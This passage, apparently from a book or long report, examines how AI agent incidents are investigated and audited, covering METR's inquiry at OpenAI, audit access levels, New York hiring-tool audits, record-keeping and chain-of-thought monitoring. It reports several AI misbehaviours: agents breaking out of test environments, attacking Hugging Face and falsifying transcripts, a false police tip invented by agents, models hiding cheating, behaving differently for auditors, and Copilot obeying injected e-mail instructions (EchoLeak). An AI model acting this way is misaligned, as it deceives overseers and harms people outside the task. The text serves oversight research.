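METR had set out its requirements for investigating such incidents before its first visit to OpenAI. It wants companies to keep a systematic log of cases in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It also wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. As The Decoder describes the proposal, the researchers should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned changes would address the cause. The table compares the access METR thinks this requires with the access the investigators had.

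| What METR wants | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Most of the relevant transcripts for one week, and almost none from before it |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
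| AI searches of the training data, for example to count similar incidents | None, although OpenAI searched its own training records |
| For the most thorough inquiries, experiments that remove part of the training data | None |

METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and accepts that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was a narrower one. It met the requirements for reconstruction fairly well but barely met those for explanation.

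The last requirement is the most expensive because it means retraining a large model, but smaller experiments could rule out some explanations. For example, a developer could train two small models on the same tasks, reward shortcuts in only one of them, and compare how often each one left its test environment when stuck.

These requirements also conflict with some reasonable responses to an incident. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in July, it wiped the live message board. OpenAI says it preserved the old system's storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. Locking away the main model reduced one risk but also made the behaviour harder to study. A company that wants to explain an incident has to decide what to preserve while it is trying to stop the damage.

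### A precedent on the company's terms

METR says the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigations, and there is a good case for this view. OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own investigation was still under way, gave them unredacted transcripts, and invited them back twice when they found that their data was incomplete. It also let them publish an account of the motive that differed in emphasis from its own. Without the inquiry, the public would have had only OpenAI's description of its agents' reasoning.

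Jackson and Ford, writing in Transformer, draw a much less favourable conclusion. They object that the company that built the model "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The company also decides what to do about the findings, and nothing would prevent the same arrangement after the next incident. They think three people and six days were plainly too few, but they don't blame the investigators, whom they describe as among the most respected in the field.

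The investigators accept much of this. Cotra has said that the public should not have to depend on companies voluntarily bringing in outsiders or sharing data. METR also acknowledges that it knew its conduct might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's draft had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

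The test with 100 random messages is one of the best features of the inquiry because it gave the investigators evidence of what they were missing and a reason to ask for more. It worked because they could compare the transcripts with a second set of records. But such a test could not reveal events outside the agreed dates or decisions they had no permission to examine. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, did not need Uber's permission to ask about its staffing or criticise its safety culture, and its findings on those subjects mattered as much as the data from the car.

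The investigation is therefore a better precedent for reconstructing an incident than for deciding who was responsible. A company may be much more willing to let outsiders study what its agents did than what its managers knew.

OpenAI mentions both kinds of control in its conclusion, writing that developers must keep their systems "under meaningful human control" and that safeguards must limit the harm those systems can do. Most of its promised changes, including stricter isolation and faster shutdowns, strengthen limits and monitoring, and OpenAI can make them whether or not its explanation is right. Its new training methods depend more on the explanation, since rewarding agents for giving up on impossible tasks will help much less if such tasks were not an important cause.

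### Why a small incident can be hard to explain too

The July incident was hard to explain partly because of its size, but a much smaller one could be too. For example, a single agent might take a routine instruction as permission to switch off its monitoring and later deny having done so.

The developer could read the whole transcript in an afternoon and see what the agent did and which instruction came before it. But the sequence of events may not show whether the agent misunderstood the limits of its task or wanted less supervision. If the instructions clearly forbid changes to the monitoring, an agent that misunderstood should leave it alone, while one that wanted less supervision might look for another way to avoid being monitored.

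The denial could likewise be a lie or a mistake. The developer could test which it was by asking similar agents about harmless actions they had taken at the same point in a long task. If they got those wrong equally often, poor recall would be the more likely explanation.

OpenAI's account of the July attack mentions "persistence", a word that could also describe this case because it fits almost any agent that goes too far in pursuit of a task. An explanation this broad is of little use unless it helps predict which instructions will lead an agent to weaken its monitoring. In the meantime, the developer could remove its agents' ability to change the monitoring. That would prevent the same failure whatever its cause, but it would not show how the agents might misread their instructions elsewhere.

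## Audits, and the records they depend on

An audit is a systematic check of a system against stated claims or standards. Unlike an investigation, which begins after a failure, an audit can find a fault before it harms anyone. Its findings depend on what the auditor is allowed to see and which records the organisation has kept.

### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. White-box access gives the auditor the model's parameters and activations, and allows the auditor to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers material other than the model itself, such as its training data, source code, documentation and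 the company's own test results.

The table applies these distinctions to the shop's refund agent, which reads dates month first. It separates training data from documents and staff because training data is used to answer different questions than the other two are.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this could establish about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send test claims and compare the answers | It wrongly refuses many recent orders placed before the 13th of a month |
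| Internals | Examine activations, or train the model further | It treats 03/11 as a date in March |
| Training data | Search the examples the model learned from | Most of the dates in its examples were in the American format |
| Documents and staff | Read messages and interview people | An engineer at the vendor knew about the fault and nobody told the shop |

Auditors need access to both the model and the organisation. They can't learn who knew about the dates by inspecting the model's parameters, and they might miss a fault that nobody had noticed if they only read e-mails.

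An auditor can learn a lot from a system's outputs alone. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves, whatever the model type. If an auditor sends the refund agent two claims that differ only in the order date, 3 November and 13 November, and only the first fails, she has most of an explanation. She can predict which other orders will fail and check her prediction the same day.

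However, she has to think of varying the date. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can try every possible input, so auditors must guess which ones matter. Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails on one request in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 random requests will see a failure with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient, because the auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use the results to find inputs that cause a failure. Training the model further can also reveal dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. With black-box access, the auditor can't separate the model's behaviour from the effects of any filters around it. If a filter blocks the model's worst answers, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model is harmless, which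 will matter as soon as someone uses the model without the filter.

In the hidden-objective experiment, the only team that failed was the one that could not see the model's internals or its training data. But few audits of deployed systems yet rely on internals. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report for which the UK government's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts, concludes that the simplest tools for reading internals have begun to appear in products, but that the more advanced ones are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them. Henry (2026) observes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the word "interpretability" appears in neither METR's nor OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident.

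### Hiring audits in New York City

An auditor who finds a fault usually can't make anyone correct it. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, writes that audits produce information but don't guarantee accountability, and that others such as regulators, courts and citizens' groups must understand and use that information. New York City's experience is a test of how much audits achieve when hardly anyone has to act on their findings.

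Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the share it selects from the most successful group. If a tool recommends 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the ratio for women is

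(40 ÷ 200) ÷ (60 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.67.

Auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race. These ratios could expose a bias like the one in the software that Herbert trusted, provided enough Black women had applied.

But the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to respond to a low one. Herbert could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software, unless another law against discrimination stopped him. The law also applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and in practice employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

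For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell these cases from violations, so Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer whose audit went badly has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

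For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, and found that auditors, too, had trouble getting the necessary data from employers and from the vendors who make the tools.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reviewed how the city enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists, and when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report a problem with one, three quarters of their calls did not reach the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one that was not complying, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 cases of possible non-compliance.

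These 17 cases are suspicions that no court has ruled on, but the law's weaknesses are fairly clear. Employers could exempt themselves, the city rarely checked, and a bad result had no automatic consequence. A better explanation of how the tools score applicants would not have fixed any of these problems. A limit, such as a requirement to stop using any tool below a certain ratio, would have done more.

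### Outside audits of frontier models

Auditors of the most advanced AI models are often highly skilled, but the law has mostly let AI companies decide whether to invite them and what to show them.

Between the start of 2026 and early November, according to its *Updates*, METR reviewed all or part of four Anthropic risk reports and evaluated one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model before release. Its staff also spent three weeks at each company trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own agents. An employee of Redwood Research joined them at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered several new weaknesses.

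These audits differ greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and state that they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers who rely only on a company's report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether the evidence is complete. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

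METR had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read their written reasoning and see unpublished evidence. METR said the companies decided which confidential evidence it could disclose but had no editorial control over the report.

Timing matters as well as access. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught failures like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for misbehaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it is preparing to do such work,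 but it is right about timing, since the model behind most of that attack was never meant for release.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in September 2026. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings, but Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo objects that the power to redact defeats the purpose. Chiodo, who also helped to develop the account of human approval as an "oracle", adds that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. The lawyer Lilian Edwards fears that auditors who work in the same office as the staff will come to adopt their views.

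Neither problem is easy to solve. The auditors who learn most about a company are likely to be those who spend the most time with its employees. Rotating auditors between companies, or having a public body pay them, might help. Publishing a list of what was redacted and why would at least let readers see how much they were missing.

A model may also behave differently for an auditor. Krywko describes experiments in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when the person seemed to work at an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Some older models mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, which made the behaviour easy to spot, but newer ones do not.

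An auditor needs a standard to check against. The refund agent has a 30-day rule, so anyone can say whether a refusal was wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI companies make few standardised, cleanly verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of their models. There are also no settled methods for measuring that risk, and until there are, she worries that talk of auditing is premature. An auditor can still check narrower claims, such as whether a company's monitors cover all of its agents. Those claims are useful because OpenAI's monitors were not running on the test that went wrong.

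### What to record about an agent

An auditor who arrives after a failure can examine only the records that someone kept. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) distinguish three kinds of cause that an investigator might need to find, and use them to work out which records to keep.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as an unclear request, a tool that isn't working or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are visible breakdowns in how the agent handled the task, in which it overlooked something, misunderstood it, chose badly or carried out a good choice wrongly. Ezell and colleagues use the word "cognitive" for convenience and don't assume that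 agents think as people do.

A single failure can have causes of all three kinds, and each suggests a different repair. The table matches each recommended record to the causes it helps identify, with examples from the kettle refund.

| Record | Kinds of cause it helps identify | What it might show about the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, and logs of the connecting software | System | The agent's instructions gave the right refund period |
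| The customer's messages and information from outside | Contextual | The customer asked clearly and gave her order number |
| Written reasoning, actions, answers and timestamps | All three | The agent wrote that the order was from March |
| System documentation and logs of changes | System | The vendor changed the date setting on 1 November |
| Details of tools, their state and their errors | Contextual | The order database returned "03/11" without stating the format |
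| Exact model version and settings, and access to the model | All three, mainly by replaying the failure | The same version makes the same mistake again |

Apart from timestamps and similar details, the only ordinary logs that help in investigating an agent's cognitive errors are those of its written reasoning and its actions. Without these, an investigator may know everything about the agent's surroundings and still not know where the agent went wrong.

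Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but the public record does not establish why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and followed them anyway. Clearly labelling outside text might solve the first problem but would not solve the second.

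Under the framework, a report on an incident would contain a redacted log, the exact version of the system and basic facts about its tools. The developer would not have to publish the full records, but would keep them and give them to investigators who asked. The developer can't access some evidence, such as the settings on a user's own computer, so investigators would have to ask the user for it.

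The plan is sensible, but Ezell and colleagues derived it from practice in fields such as aviation and did not test it on agents. An experiment could give investigators different subsets of the records from known failures and count how often they find the cause. That would show, for example, whether tool information is worth keeping for as long as written reasoning.

Companies also have to be able to read the records they keep. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes one evaluation of an agent that generated almost 13 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. AI assistants can summarise such a record, but evaluators have so much freedom in how they instruct the assistants that two teams may reach different conclusions from the same transcript. *Transect* therefore provides a tool that links each label an assistant applies to the passages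 it is based on. A reader can then check a few important claims without reading the whole transcript, but may not notice what the assistant left out.

### Why written reasoning may not give the real cause

An auditor has reason to keep looking even if the agent's reasoning gives the order's date as March. The model produced that reasoning too, and it may leave out what actually determined the answer.

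Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent. The students who named Tide after memorising "ocean-moon" had similarly misexplained their own choice. An investigator who read only the models' arguments would have looked for errors of logic and missed the cause, which was the position of the correct answers in the examples.

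Training explains part of the difficulty. Developers usually reward a model for its final answer, so reasoning that helps it reach a good answer becomes more common, whether or not it mentions everything that influenced the answer. This also has an advantage. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that if training doesn't directly reward or penalise the reasoning, the reasoning may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

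That advantage can disappear if training does affect the reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI research which found that penalising models for reasoning about how to cheat can lead them to hide undesirable behaviour. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks and admits 90 of them in its reasoning. After its developer penalises such admissions, the model takes 60 shortcuts on the same tasks and admits 36, so the number it doesn't admit rises from 10 to 24.

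Someone who monitored only the reasoning would miss 10 shortcuts before the penalty and 24 afterwards. She would also see admitted shortcuts fall by 60 percent and might take that as an improvement. To detect the rise in missed shortcuts, the developer would need a way to identify them without relying on the model to admit them. An outside auditor would need this too, and would also have to know about the penalty, which she might learn only from the developer's training records.

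A model's written reasoning can help catch misbehaviour even if it omits the cause. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, the reasoning only has to let a monitor identify what matters about the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It doesn't have to describe faithfully how the model reached its answer. If an agent writes that it will copy the customer database, a monitor can stop it without knowing whether a malicious e-mail, a badly worded request or its training caused this. An investigator who wants to prevent the next attempt has to find out which it was. She can treat the reasoning as unverified evidence and test it by changing the e-mail or the request and running the agent again.

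Even the weaker use may not last. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the models the institute tests before release. In May, Taylor and colleagues had predicted this kind of decline. They identified more than 20 ways oversight could deteriorate, such as models storing their memories as numbers instead of text, and thought new methods were not yet mature enough to compensate.

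### Two arguments for keeping AI readable

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) draw the legal conclusion from this trend that AI whose reasoning nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not pursue more capable systems at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. They are responding to a series of incidents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic agents submitted to a real police department.

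The false tip supports their view. If a person had submitted it, police would want to know whether she was lying, mistaken or following someone's orders, because the answer affects who is at fault and what should happen next. The same questions arise for the agent's developer. If the agent's reasoning showed it had invented the tip to complete a task, and earlier transcripts showed similar inventions, the developer should have seen the danger. If the reasoning was unreadable, the developer could more easily claim nobody could have known.

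Accountability is still possible when an AI system is unreadable. Courts have never been able to read a defendant's thoughts, so they infer intentions from conduct, and for some harms they don't ask about intentions at all. A law could make developers pay for false tips whatever the agent was doing, or treat the choice of an unreadable system for sensitive work as careless in itself. But accountability becomes cruder, because it is harder to tell a careful developer from a reckless one. That distinction may matter little to people whom the police wrongly question, but it matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame and which practices to forbid.

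Readable reasoning is of little use, however, if the agent can alter the record of it. In the METR post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that people who treat an AI system as a possible adversary should treat its transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input. They should also protect the systems that record and display this material as organisations protect critical security systems. Rein accepts that current AI systems are relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. But agents in the Hugging Face incident had already falsified parts of their transcripts, so these precautions do not seem premature.

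In practice, this would mean keeping the log on a system that the agent can't write to or delete from, and having the tools record their own actions instead of relying on the agent's account of them. If the shop's system also published a cryptographic commitment to each log entry as soon as it recorded it, outsiders could detect any later change by the agent or the shop. Commitments wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start, so the shop would also need a second source, such as the bank's record of a refund that the agent claims to have paid. A transcript may also contain text meant to mislead an AI model that reads it, as the EchoLeak e-mail misled Copilot, so that model needs protection too.

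Securing records in this way is a form of control by limits, and it works even if no one can explain why an agent might falsify its log.

### What the records cost

For ordinary text, storage is the smallest cost. Suppose the large retailer's agent handles 2,000 requests a day and processes 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes of text, on each. A year of complete transcripts would take up about 29 gigabytes and cost a few dollars to keep.

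Saving the model's internal computations would take a lot of storage. A model with 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers for every token, at two bytes a number, generates about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token. That is 13 gigabytes per request and 26 terabytes a day. Nobody has to store them, because an investigator who has the transcript and the same version of the model can run the text through it again and recover almost exactly the same activations. Preserving old versions of the model is therefore more important than saving everything it computes, but a vendor that replaces its model may see no reason to keep the old one, or may refuse to let a customer use it.

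Privacy is a more serious objection. The refund agent's transcripts will include one customer's explanation that she returned a blood pressure monitor because her husband had died, and the delivery address of another who is hiding from a violent partner. A thief who copied the log could harm both of them. Deleting conversations every night would protect them, but it would also leave the woman with the kettle no record to support her complaint.

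Developers usually compromise by keeping records for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers could arrange for Anthropic to store nothing. Wrongly refusing a refund doesn't violate a usage policy, so if a customer complained after six weeks, the developer would probably have deleted its copy. The EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would be long enough to cover her complaint, but it doesn't apply to refunds. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as giving financial advice or making purchases from a user's account. The shop could also remove names and addresses after a month and keep the dates, the policy and the decision, which would be enough to find the fault.

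Companies that refuse outsiders access to model internals and training data usually cite trade secrets. Casper and colleagues think companies can reduce the risk of leaks by letting auditors work in a secure room, or run any test they like on the model without being able to copy it. Auditors' own security also matters. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Companies can reasonably insist on precautions against leaks, but refusing all access because of that risk is less reasonable, since accountants and safety inspectors routinely handle secrets.

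The hardest drawback to estimate is the possible loss of capability. A developer that insists on readable reasoning may have to reject designs in which a model reasons in long lists of numbers without putting its intermediate steps into words. The experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant, so nobody knows how much capability a developer would lose by avoiding them.

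How much accuracy is worth giving up for a readable model depends on the task. Suppose an unreadable model decides 99.5 percent of refund requests correctly and a readable one 99 percent. On 2,000 requests a day, the unreadable model makes 10 fewer mistakes, and a clerk with the receipt can correct either model's mistakes. The retailer might reasonably choose the unreadable model for refunds. The same choice would be much harder to defend for an agent that can reach other companies' servers, because there may be no record to check its work against, and its operator may first learn of a mistake from someone the agent has attacked.
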